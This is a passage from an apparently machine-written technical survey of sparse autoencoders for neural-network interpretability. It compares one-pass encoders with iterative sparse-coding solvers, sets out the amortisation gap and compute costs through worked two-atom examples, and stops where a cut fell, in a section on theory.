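# Amortised encoders for assigning neural network activations to learned features

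## Features, sparse codes and the encoder that assigns them

Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that researchers train to decompose the internal states of larger ones. Each internal state is a long list of numbers, and the aim is to rewrite it as a sum of a few meaningful components, drawn from a large stock that is also learned during training. Even with a good stock, some method must determine which components are present in a given state, and how strongly. A sparse autoencoder does this in a single pass with a learned formula called the encoder, whereas sparse coding, a method from the 1990s, solves a new optimisation problem for every state. The encoder needs far less computation, but its results can be worse. Wrong decompositions may also come from a bad stock of components or a poorly chosen criterion for what counts as a good decomposition.

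### Features as directions

An activation is the vector y of M numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input position, such as one word of a text. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the M-dimensional space that each stand for one concept.

The idea predicts that the activations for separate concepts should add up, and Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this on a vision network in *From superposition to sparse codes*. The activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball summed to nearly the activations for a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together, and over ten further examples the match was statistically significant in the activations but not in the raw pixels. Ten examples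 is a small sample, and some concepts fit the idea badly. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that networks arrange days and months on circles, which no single direction captures, though they add that a circle can also arise from ordinary one-dimensional features squeezed into a small space.

A space of M dimensions has room for only M mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may need many more features than that. Networks normally store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a read-out along one direction also picks up any other active features that overlap with it. This interference is tolerable because most features are inactive most of the time.

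Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the activation is the first feature's value minus the second's. A read-out rule takes the activation's positive part as the value of the first feature and its negative part as the value of the second. This rule fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². As p shrinks, the rule accounts for nearly all the variation in each feature, whereas the best linear read-out accounts for at most half, however rare the features are. How much an interpreter can learn from an activation therefore depends on the read-out rule as well as on the activation.

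In general form the model is

y ≈ Dz

where D, the dictionary, is a matrix whose N columns are the feature directions, and z, the sparse code, lists N strengths of which at most K are not zero. When N exceeds M, infinitely many different z give the same y. Sparsity is what singles one out.

### The sparse coding objective

Nobody knows D or z for a trained network, so both have to come from the activations. Sparse coding looks for the pair that minimises

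Σ ( ‖y − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ| )

where the outer sum runs over all activations in the data and each activation has its own z. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the absolute strengths, charges for every bit of feature strength, and the number λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The columns of D must have length 1; otherwise one could lower the charge for free by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller.

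This formula involves two tasks: learning D, and finding z for a given activation while D stays fixed. The second is called per-sample inference when it is solved separately for each activation. Sparse coding alternates between the two, solving for the codes and then improving the dictionary given those codes. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, designed their experiments to separate the two tasks, because a good dictionary does not guarantee good codes.

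Klindt and colleagues describe the second task as non-convex and NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all cases in reasonable time. This is true of the version that counts the nonzero strengths. The version that sums the absolute strengths is convex when D is fixed, so an iterative algorithm reaches the minimum given enough iterations, but it must be run again for each activation.

The objective also has a probabilistic interpretation, which *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail. If activations are Dz plus Gaussian noise, and codes with a lower penalty have a higher prior probability, then for a suitable λ the code that minimises the objective is the most probable code given the activation. If these assumptions are false, the objective still has a minimum, but there is less reason to think the code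 that minimises it is the right one.

### The encoder and its three rules

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps the dictionary and replaces the per-activation search with a formula:

z = σ(Wy + b),  ŷ = Dz + c

The left-hand equation is the encoder. The matrix W has one row per feature, so multiplying W by y and adding the offsets b gives each feature a raw score. The rule σ then sets most scores to zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the code. Three choices of σ are common.

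- ReLU keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adds the penalty on total strength, as in sparse coding.
- JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold θⱼ, which training sets separately for each feature. The penalty falls on the number of active features instead of their strengths.
- TopK keeps the K largest scores and needs no penalty, since K fixes the number of active features directly.

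For raw scores of 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.9, ReLU gives (0.2, 1.5, 0, 0.9), JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.5 gives (0, 1.5, 0, 0.9), and TopK with K = 1 gives (0, 1.5, 0, 0). The penalty used with ReLU is lower when strengths are smaller, even if the set of active features stays the same, so the strengths come out too low. JumpReLU and TopK avoid this. But none of the three corrects a feature's score for what the other active features already explain, and that correction is most of what assigning features involves when their directions overlap.

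Training adjusts W, b, D and c together by gradient descent on one loss. The learned dictionary therefore reconstructs activations well from the codes this encoder can produce, but a better inference method might work best with a different dictionary.

The main argument for encoding in a single pass is that it takes less computation. A text of a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) yields a billion activations at every layer of a language model. Klindt and colleagues point out that sparse coding has to solve an inference problem at every step of learning the dictionary, and again for every activation analysed later. An SAE encoder needs only one matrix multiplication. A second argument, which Shi and colleagues trace to some of the early SAE work, is that the network itself processes its activations with linear maps followed by simple nonlinearities, so it may be unable to use a feature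 that only an iterative solver can extract. If so, a weak encoder helps to avoid extracting features the network cannot use. Proponents of this second argument did not test it.

### Amortised inference and its gap

In statistics, replacing many separate optimisations with one learned function is called amortised inference. An early source for the term is *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014). Gershman and Goodman observed that standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice as much computation, and argued that human reasoning reuses earlier answers. Marino (2020), in *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections*, explains that amortisation means spreading out a cost. Here the cost is the computation needed for inference, which is done in advance during training.

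Amortisation became common through variational inference, where a model explains each observation by hidden variables and the goal is to find the probability distribution of those variables given the observation. The exact distribution is usually too hard to compute, so one picks the closest member of a simple family, such as the Gaussians. The traditional method fits a separate mean and variance for every observation. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which instead trains one encoder network to output the mean and variance for any observation, jointly with the model that generates the data. An SAE has the same structure, but its encoder outputs a sparse code instead of a distribution.

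Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much of the total shortfall comes from the shortcut. They split the shortfall into an approximation gap, which comes from the simple family, and an amortisation gap, which comes from using the encoder instead of the best member of that family for each observation. To measure the amortisation gap, they optimised the distribution separately for each image and compared the result with the encoder's. On a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the encoder accounted for 37 of the 52 nats of shortfall (a nat is a unit of log-likelihood). On handwritten digits, the two gaps were about equal.

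For sparse codes the definition is simpler. Write Q(z) for the objective on one activation, ‖y − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|, and f(y) for the encoder's code. Then

amortisation gap = Q(f(y)) − min Q(z)

with the minimum taken over all allowed codes and with D and λ the same in both terms. It is never negative. For a TopK encoder the natural comparison is with the best reconstruction that uses at most K features.

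An arrangement from Shi and colleagues gives a case small enough to work by hand. It has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and no negative strengths. The encoder takes the overlap of y with each direction and applies a ReLU. When one feature is present alone, its overlaps with the other two directions are negative, so the ReLU sets both to zero and the code is exact. If features 1 and 2 are present together, each at strength 1, the overlaps are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features at half strength. With λ = 0.1, this code has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.10, for a total of 0.35. The best code, (0.9, 0.9, 0), has a total of 0.19, so the gap is 0.16. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the pair but give any feature that appears alone twice its correct strength. No weights get both cases exactly right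 at all strengths. The row for feature 1 would have to give 1 along the first direction and 0 along the other two, but the three directions sum to zero, so the row's three outputs must also sum to zero.

### Where a wrong code can come from

The formula compares the encoder's code with the best code under the same dictionary and objective, not with the features that were actually active in the network. A code may therefore have no gap and still be wrong about those features, and a gap may have more than one cause.

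| Fault | Gap on training activations | Gap on new activations | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder too simple to represent the right mapping | large | large | a more expressive encoder, or per-sample inference |
| Encoder badly trained | large | large | better training of the same encoder, or per-sample inference |
| Encoder does not generalise | small | large | training on wider data, or per-sample inference |
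| Wrong dictionary | can be zero | can be zero | a different dictionary |
| Objective rewards an unintended code | can be zero | can be zero | a different objective |

Per-sample inference corrects all three encoder faults. If results improve when it replaces the encoder, the encoder was at fault, but the improvement doesn't show which of the faults it had.

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, give two conditions for closing the amortisation gap. There must be an ideal function from each observation to its best answer, and the class of encoders must be rich enough to contain it. Ordinary sparse coding meets the first condition, because once D and λ are fixed, the set of best codes depends only on y. But the class of one-pass encoders is limited, and O'Neill and colleagues prove that under certain conditions such an encoder must leave a gap. Cremer and colleagues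 tested something close to a one-pass encoder when they froze a trained decoder and fitted a new encoder with no hidden layers. The amortisation gap was 43 nats, compared with 2 nats from the choice of family. Their encoder produced Gaussians rather than sparse codes, so the number does not carry over, but it shows that a linear map can do very badly at a task that a deeper network does tolerably.

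Bad training is harder to identify because its effects look like those of limited capacity. Margossian and Blei found that on some problems amortised inference was much more sensitive to the random seed than separate optimisation was, which suggests a problem with training rather than capacity. SAEs also have their own problem of dead features, which never become active, so their encoder rows and dictionary columns both have little opportunity to learn. Shi and colleagues report that without countermeasures up to 90% of a large dictionary can end up dead, and that a better recipe reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

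An encoder can also do well on its training data and badly on other data. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits for so long that its performance on unseen digits got steadily worse. To diagnose the cause, they froze the decoder and refitted only the encoder on the unseen digits. Most of the deterioration disappeared, so most of the overfitting had been in the encoder. Making an encoder more expressive can therefore fix one that is too simple but also lead to overfitting. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too weak an encoder widens the amortisation gap while too expressive a one harms generalisation, and Cremer and colleagues saw their larger encoder overfit. These results come from deep encoders trained on small image sets. An SAE encoder is a single layer trained on far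 more data, so memorising its inputs seems less of a danger than meeting unfamiliar ones, such as new kinds of text or new combinations of features. Klindt and colleagues list such shifts as an open question.

If the dictionary is wrong, even the best code can only combine wrong features. Dictionary faults and encoder faults can be told apart partly by how they respond to more data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) simulated 100 features, 10 of them active at a time, in 47 dimensions. It scored methods by the mean correlation coefficient, the average correlation between learned and true features after the best one-to-one matching. Dictionary learning with per-sample inference rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 by the time it had a thousand training samples, and SAEs did not close the gap with any amount of data. This result alone does not show that the SAE's dictionary is sound, because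 the SAE learned its dictionary and encoder together, and a fault in one can cause a fault in the other. Cremer and colleagues measured a similar effect in variational autoencoders. The best simple Gaussian fell 1.4 nats short of the true distribution when they trained with simple Gaussians, but 25 nats short when they trained with a more flexible family, because the generating model had adapted to the inference method used in training. An SAE's dictionary may likewise have adapted to its encoder, and changing the encoder later would not undo this.

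Minimising the objective can produce the wrong code even when the dictionary is correct and the inference is exact. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, if negative strengths are allowed, the pair of features 1 and 2 can be coded as feature 3 alone, at strength −0.95. This code has an objective value of about 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the true code, so exact inference returns the one feature that was absent. Similarly, in real SAEs, one feature for a combination of two properties gives a lower objective value than two features for the properties separately. This is one cause of feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one is active in its place.

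Mencattini and colleagues found another case in vision models. The usual objective scores each image patch separately, so the total doesn't depend on how the patches are arranged. It therefore doesn't favour a feature that covers a whole object over several that cover scattered pieces. They added terms that reward agreement between neighbouring patches, and recovery of the true features improved in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, though reconstruction got somewhat worse. They also gave the encoder access to neighbouring patches, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, even a perfect solver for the old objective would not necessarily keep an object's pieces together in one feature.

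## Methods of computing a code, from one pass to many steps

Suppose a dictionary contains two unit-length atoms, d₁ and d₂, with an inner product of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees). An activation contains the first at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, so y = 2d₁ + d₂. The dictionary is correct and there is no noise, so the only task is to recover 2 and 1 from y. Four standard methods give four different answers.

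| Method | Strength of d₁ | Strength of d₂ | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder with the dictionary as its weights | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Joint least squares | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| L1 penalty of 0.3, solved exactly | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

### One pass, with or without hidden layers

The simplest encoder reuses the dictionary as its weights and takes the inner product of y with each atom. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, write out what each of these readings contains:

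reading for feature i = zᵢ + Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ) zⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the strength one wants, and the sum is interference. In the example, d₁ reads 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and d₂ reads 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The weaker feature comes off worse, because its stronger neighbour leaks into it.

Interference also makes it harder to tell which features are active. If d₁ is present alone at strength 2, the reading for d₂ is 1, the same as when d₂ is present alone at strength 1. No threshold on that reading can distinguish the two cases. A TopK rule with K = 1 identifies the active feature in both cases because it compares the readings for d₁ and d₂, but it misses d₂ when both features are present.

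A trained encoder can learn its own weights instead of reusing the dictionary. With only these two atoms, it could compute the strength of d₁ as 4/3 of the first reading minus 2/3 of the second, swap the two readings for d₂, and get exactly 2 and 1. This works because there are no more atoms than dimensions. When atoms outnumber dimensions, no single matrix can undo the overlaps for every sparse code, as in the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees.

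A multilayer encoder puts one or more hidden layers before the code, z = σ(W₂ σ(W₁y)), so it can compute intermediate quantities and use them to correct the scores. O'Neill and colleagues trained one on activations from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, using a hidden layer of 8,448 units and a dictionary of 16,896 atoms. The decoder stayed linear, so each feature still corresponded to one direction. The extra layer makes this encoder use about 11.5 times as much computation as a one-pass encoder for the same dictionary. Like the one-pass encoder, it has no built-in access to the dictionary, so it has to learn from examples which atoms overlap and by how much.

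### LISTA

Gregor and LeCun proposed a more specialised multilayer encoder in 2010. They called it LISTA, for learned iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, use a compact version:

u = Uy + b
z ← ReLU(u)
z ← ReLU(u + Sz), repeated a fixed number of times

The first two lines are an ordinary one-pass encoder, and the third revises its output. The matrix S has a row and a column for every feature, and its off-diagonal entries let the current strength of one feature lower the score of another.

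If U in the two-atom example is 2/3 of the transposed dictionary, both offsets are −0.2, and S has 1/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, the first pass gives strengths of 1.47 and 1.13. One revision changes them to 1.58 and 1.02, and another to 1.65 and 0.95. The gap widens as each revision assigns d₁ more of the evidence it shares with d₂. The strengths settle at 1.8 and 0.8, but take about ten rounds to get within 0.01 of those values.

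These weights come from ISTA, a solver that needs no training. LISTA instead trains the weights to reach a good code in fewer steps. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) motivates this by explaining that each iteration of a solver can be regarded as a network layer, but the resulting network may need many layers to converge. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Gregor and LeCun's network needed only 10 to 20 layers to match the quality that the accelerated solver FISTA reached in over 100 iterations. In the version described there, each layer has its own matrices and thresholds instead of sharing one S.

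LISTA is trained to approximate the solution of the sparse coding problem for a given dictionary, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its encoder and dictionary jointly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues that the SAE can therefore learn any mapping that reconstructs the training data well, including shortcuts that depend on which features usually occur together. LISTA has a more definite target, but it is still amortised and can fail on unfamiliar data.

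### Matching pursuit and gradient pursuit

Matching pursuit picks features one at a time. It keeps a residual r, the part of the activation not yet explained, which at the start is y itself. Each step does three things:

1. Find the atom dⱼ with the largest inner product with r.
2. Set the strength zⱼ to that inner product.
3. Subtract zⱼdⱼ from r.

In the example, the first step picks d₁ at strength 2.5, leaving r = −0.5d₁ + d₂. The second step picks d₂ at strength 0.75, its inner product with this residual. The squared length of the residual falls from 7 to 0.75 and then to 0.19. The strength of d₁ is still too high because the algorithm set it before accounting for d₂, and the strength of d₂ is too low because the first step subtracted some of its contribution.

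Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned this procedure into a trainable encoder, the matching pursuit SAE or MP-SAE. They unroll a fixed number of steps and train the dictionary by backpropagating through them. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, describes it as a TopK autoencoder with the dictionary as its encoder weights, except that it picks features one at a time instead of all at once. In the example, d₂ gets 0.75 instead of 2 only because of this difference. The number of features can also vary between activations. Chanin's version stops when the reconstruction error falls below a threshold, when it selects the same feature repeatedly, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps, which limits the running time on difficult inputs.

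The residual after each step is orthogonal to the atom just chosen, but not necessarily to the earlier ones. Costa and colleagues found that it was often nearly orthogonal to those too. They also point out that the reconstruction error never increases from one step to the next, so a user can ask for more features without retraining the encoder. But better reconstruction does not show that the choices were right. Matching pursuit cannot drop a feature once chosen, and a bad early choice changes the residual on which every later choice depends. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* adds that the final code is not the global minimum of any fixed objective, since it depends on the order of selection.

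Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects the strengths by using least squares to refit all the chosen features together after each selection. In the example, this gives exactly 2 and 1. When atoms overlap, the right strength for one feature depends on the strength of the other, so setting them one at a time gives the wrong values even when the choice of features is correct.

Fast exact solvers for the least squares step rely on matrix decompositions, which run poorly on graphics processors and similar chips. Smith discusses the problem in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Conmy, Nanda and colleagues, 2024), a collection of research notes from Google DeepMind. The team wanted to insert reconstructions into a running language model without moving activations off the chip. Smith's solution was gradient pursuit, an existing algorithm that replaces the exact refit with one gradient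 step on all the chosen features:

g = Dᵀr, with the entries for unchosen features set to zero
c = Dg
α = (c · r) / (c · c)
z ← max(z + αg, 0)

Here g is the direction in which to change the strengths, and c is the effect of that change on the reconstruction. The formula for α gives the step length that most reduces the squared error ‖r − αc‖², which is quadratic in α. The inner products in Dᵀr require no extra computation, because the algorithm already computes them to choose the next feature. The last line keeps strengths from going negative, as SAE users normally require. It can also return a strength to zero, so gradient pursuit can drop a feature.

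One gradient step only partly refits the strengths. In the two-atom example, two steps of gradient pursuit give strengths of 2.5 and 0.75, the same as matching pursuit. A third step lowers the first strength to 2.125, and a fourth raises the second to about 0.94. With many features, each refit corrects earlier strengths while the algorithm is still adding features. The effect on the codes of real autoencoders has to be measured.

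### ISTA and FISTA

The pursuit methods limit the number of features. ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, instead minimises the sparse coding objective

½‖y − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The factor of one half is a common convention in this literature. It makes λ = 0.3 here equivalent to λ = 0.6 in the version without it. Evtimova and LeCun divide each iteration into two steps. For non-negative strengths they are:

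z ← z + ηDᵀ(y − Dz)  (gradient step)
z ← max(z − ηλ, 0)  (shrinkage step)

The atoms' combined overlap limits the step size η, which can be at most 2/3 in the example. The first step raises a feature's strength if its atom still points towards the unexplained part of y, and lowers it if the other features have explained too much. The second step subtracts a fixed amount from every strength and sets any negative result to zero.

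If the code starts at zero, the first iteration computes ReLU(ηDᵀy − ηλ), which is a one-pass ReLU encoder with weights ηDᵀ and bias −ηλ. A solver improves on this encoder only through its later iterations, where the term DᵀDz feeds each feature's strength back into the scores of the others. Vafaii and colleagues call this kind of feedback explaining away, and give the example of a lawn that could be wet from rain or from a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the lawn looks the same.

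The same feedback lets ISTA correct its choice of features. Suppose again that d₁ is present alone at strength 2. The first iteration activates both atoms, at 1.13 and 0.47. As the coefficient of d₁ grows, d₁ accounts for more of what was first attributed to d₂, and by the fourth iteration the coefficient of d₂ is back at exactly zero. A later iteration could reactivate d₂ if the residual matched it closely enough. Matching pursuit would have avoided this mistake, since subtracting d₁ leaves nothing to explain, but it can't undo a wrong selection when it does make one.

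Exact zeros depend on the shrinkage step. O'Neill and colleagues ran a related method, the locally competitive algorithm, on the GPT-2 activations, with 100 gradient-based steps per batch. Most of the resulting strengths were tiny but none was exactly zero, so the researchers had to treat values below 0.00001 as inactive. The number of active features then depends partly on the cut-off chosen.

When both atoms are present, ISTA converges to strengths of 1.8 and 0.8 instead of the true 2 and 1. The penalty lowers the strengths, an effect known as shrinkage. More iterations will not remove it, because ISTA minimises the objective and the shrunken code has a lower value (0.84) than the true code (0.90). Refitting the strengths of the selected features by least squares, without the penalty, restores 2 and 1 in this case. This works only if the selected features are right, and in a larger dictionary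 the penalty can also affect which features are selected.

FISTA, the fast version of ISTA, adds momentum. Before each gradient step it moves the code a little further in the direction of its last change:

x = z + ((tₖ₋₁ − 1) / tₖ)(z − z′)

where z′ is the code one iteration earlier and t grows according to tₖ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ₋₁²)) / 2, starting from 1. The gradient step then starts from x instead of z. After five iterations on the two-atom example, ISTA's strengths are still off by 0.066 from 1.8 and 0.8, and FISTA's by 0.014. For FISTA, the excess of the objective over its minimum shrinks at least in proportion to 1/k² after k iterations.

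*Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives 100 to 300 as the usual number of FISTA steps, compared with 10 to 20 for LISTA and one per active feature for matching pursuit. Vafaii and colleagues used 10 inference steps when they evaluated BeFOND, their own iterative method, on language-model activations, and 20 for a variational baseline. BeFOND's step count is not directly comparable with FISTA's, because BeFOND estimates the probability that each feature is on instead of solving the L1 problem.

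### Starting from the encoder's output

Semi-amortised inference runs a few solver steps starting from the encoder's code. In the two-atom example, three ISTA iterations from the encoder's output of 2.5 and 2 leave each strength 0.074 away from its final value, compared with 0.148 after three iterations from zero. Starting from the encoder's code halves the error, but fewer than two extra iterations from zero would also halve it.

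The L1 problem is convex for a fixed dictionary, so the starting point affects only how long the solver takes to converge. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* confirmed this on synthetic data. After 100 FISTA iterations, starting from the SAE's code and starting from zeros recovered the true features equally well. With 1 to 10 iterations, starting from the SAE's code helped modestly for a TopK autoencoder and hardly at all for the other types. A good starting point matters more for objectives with several local minima, where it can determine which minimum the solver finds.

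Evtimova and LeCun also use the encoder during training. At each training step, the encoder computes initial codes and a modified FISTA improves them. The encoder then learns to predict the improved codes, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the data from them. A penalty on the distance between FISTA's codes and the encoder's steers FISTA towards codes the encoder can learn. This helps the encoder, but FISTA no longer optimises the original objective, so a small distance between the two sets of codes need not mean a small amortisation gap.

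*Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) compares such a hybrid with ISTA, an accelerated solver and a LISTA-style encoder alone, all in a model with several layers of dictionaries. The four methods use the same objective and architecture, but each learns its own dictionaries, so differences in their results may come from the dictionaries rather than the codes.

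Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) argue in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* that sharing one encoder across all inputs conflicts with finding the best code for each input. They propose a group of encoders, each of which still computes a code in one pass. Inference still takes little compute, but the method does not refine individual codes after that pass.

### What the steps cost

A one-pass encoder multiplies an N-by-M matrix by the activation, which takes N × M multiplications. A FISTA step takes about twice as many, because it multiplies by D to compute the reconstruction and by D's transpose to compare the residual with every atom. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* used 200 steps for evaluation, which is about as much computation as 400 encoder passes per activation.

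The same work recommends computing the matrix I − ηDᵀD in advance, so that each iteration needs only one product. But that matrix is N by N, so the product requires as much arithmetic as N/M encoder passes. This saves arithmetic only if the dictionary has fewer than twice as many atoms as the activation has dimensions. Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, has 2,304-dimensional activations. With a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, the precomputed version would take about seven encoder passes per step instead of two. LISTA's learned N-by-N matrix does not generally factor into two thinner ones, so LISTA has to compute the larger product at each step, which offsets much of what it saves by taking fewer steps.

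The table below gives these counts for the Gemma case, assuming 50 active features, dense matrix products throughout, and a multilayer encoder whose hidden layer is half as wide as the dictionary.

| Method | Steps | Cost in encoder passes | Can drop a chosen feature | Trainable end to end | Use of parallel hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 1 | 1 | chooses only once | yes | full |
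| Multilayer encoder | 2 layers | about 4 | chooses only once | yes | full |
| LISTA | 10–20 layers | about 70–140 | yes | yes | full |
| Matching pursuit | 50 | about 50 | no | yes | limited |
| Gradient pursuit | 50 | about 150 | yes | normally run on a fixed dictionary | good |
| FISTA | 100–300 | 200–600 | yes | no, alternates with dictionary updates | full |
| Encoder plus 10 FISTA steps | 11 | about 21 | yes | the encoder is; the solver has nothing to train | full |

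Matching pursuit can take less computation than this. If one stores the inner products between all pairs of atoms, each step after the first only has to update N numbers, which is the figure *Stop Probing, Start Coding* lists. The paper still rates matching pursuit as the worst fit for parallel hardware, because each choice depends on the residual from the previous one. FISTA's steps also have to run in sequence, but each of them updates every feature at once.

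In the Gemma case, one encoder pass takes about 38 million multiplications, a small fraction of what the language model performs per token. Two hundred FISTA steps take about 15 billion, several times what the model performs per token.

Running time depends on more than the number of arithmetic operations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports times for DL-FISTA, which learns a dictionary by alternating between 200-iteration FISTA runs and dictionary updates. On synthetic data with up to 1,000 features, DL-FISTA took about as long as training the SAEs, probably because problems this small leave much of a graphics processor idle. With more features, the time rose to as much as 6,000 seconds, growing most steeply above 10,000 features. These times include learning the dictionary, so they do not show how long FISTA takes to code new activations with an existing dictionary.

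A method may need little computation to train but a lot to use, or the reverse. Training an SAE takes five or six encoder-sized matrix products per activation, for the encoder, the decoder and their gradients. A solver that runs 100 steps takes about 200, so it would have to learn from roughly a thirty-fifth as much data to keep the total computation the same. This is possible if better codes make the dictionary easier to learn. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* used only 50,000 tokens to train DL-FISTA on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Methods that backpropagate through their inference steps also need more memory, since they normally have to store every intermediate code. Vafaii and colleagues avoid this by deriving a direct update rule for the dictionary, though they acknowledge that BeFOND still needs more computation than a one-pass autoencoder.

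Iterative optimisation can be limited to either training or inference. Evtimova and LeCun run FISTA during training and can then use the encoder alone, so encoding each later activation takes little compute. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* suggests, as a practical compromise, training a dictionary with an SAE or LISTA and running FISTA only to compute the final codes. O'Neill and colleagues compare methods by the total number of operations in training and inference. In one of their synthetic experiments, they trained for 100,000 steps and tested on 1,024 samples, so that total is a poor guide to the compute needed for a dictionary trained once and then applied to billions of activations.

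Many-step methods are more practical when there are few activations to analyse. Running 200 FISTA steps on a 1,000-token prompt takes only as much compute as encoding 400,000 tokens in one pass. Doing the same for a billion tokens, as one might to find the texts that activate each feature most strongly, takes as much as encoding 400 billion.

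## What theory says one pass can recover

A one-pass ReLU encoder can fail to recover the correct code even when each activation has only one. One example has three atoms in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2), with only one active at a time, at any positive strength. Each activation lies on one of three rays from the origin, so its direction identifies the active atom and its length gives the strength. For the encoder's row for the third atom to output zero whenever the first atom is active, its first weight must be zero or less. Its second weight must also be zero or less, so that it outputs zero when the second atom is active. But the third atom is a positive combination of the other two, so the row cannot give it a positive score.

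A threshold helps only if the strengths vary little. The row (1, 1) gives the first two atoms a score equal to their strength and the third a score √2 times its strength. A threshold can separate the third atom from the first two if the largest possible strength is less than √2 times the smallest, and no other row works for a wider range of strengths.

TopK with K = 1 solves the problem at every strength when the dictionary is used as the weights. If the third atom is active at strength s, the scores are 0.71s, 0.71s and s. If the first is active, they are s, 0 and 0.71s. The largest score always belongs to the active atom and equals its strength. The same holds for any dictionary of distinct unit-length atoms if only one is active at a time and its strength is positive, because a unit vector overlaps with itself more than with any other unit vector.

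### When a sparse code is unique

If two of these atoms could be active together, no encoder could determine from the activation (1, 1) whether the first and second atoms were each active at strength 1 or the third alone was active at strength 1.41.

Suppose that two codes z and z′, each with at most K active features, give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2K nonzero entries. So if strengths can have either sign, codes are unique exactly when every set of 2K atoms is linearly independent. In a plane, any three atoms are dependent, so codes can be unique only when K = 1. If strengths must be non-negative, codes can be unique under weaker conditions.

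Independence is not enough in practice, because nearly dependent atoms let a little noise change the code completely. The restricted isometry property (RIP) is a stronger requirement. It holds at order 2K with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries. In words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every such vector. Any δ below 1 rules out Dv = 0 and so guarantees unique codes. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a stronger classical result. If δ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, then the code with the smallest total strength among those that reconstruct the activation is the true one, and moderate noise causes only moderate errors.

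The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the opening example, neighbouring atoms overlap by 0.71, so δ = 0.71 for pairs. Minimising total strength still works, because coding one unit of the third atom as itself takes a total strength of 1, while coding it as a mixture of the other two takes 1.41.

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It gives the number of dimensions, M, needed to recover K active features from a dictionary of N. A random dictionary almost certainly has the restricted isometry property (RIP), which makes this recovery possible, once M exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) proved that no linear compression can use fewer dimensions, up to a constant factor, even if recovery only has to succeed with a fixed probability for each signal.

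*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an early study of how small networks store features, interpreted this as a limit on superposition. If K stays fixed, the number of features N can grow exponentially with M. But if each new feature is active with the same probability p, K grows with N, and M must be at least of the order of N p log(1/p). N can therefore grow at most in proportion to M. For p = 1/1000 and a constant of 1 in this bound, the limit is about 145 features per dimension.

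These results assume that the dictionary is known. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examines when the dictionary itself is unique, comparing rival dictionaries by size and by the number of features they need per input. If the true codes include every combination of features, any rival that is efficient by both measures must sometimes use at least twice as many active features as the true dictionary. This holds even if the rival drops only one atom. A dictionary can therefore be identifiable in principle even if its size is not known in advance, provided that rare combinations occur in the data.

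### The amortisation gap theorem

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder cannot fully recover the features, even where compressed sensing guarantees that they can be recovered. Their proof compares what the encoder has to output with the number of input dimensions.

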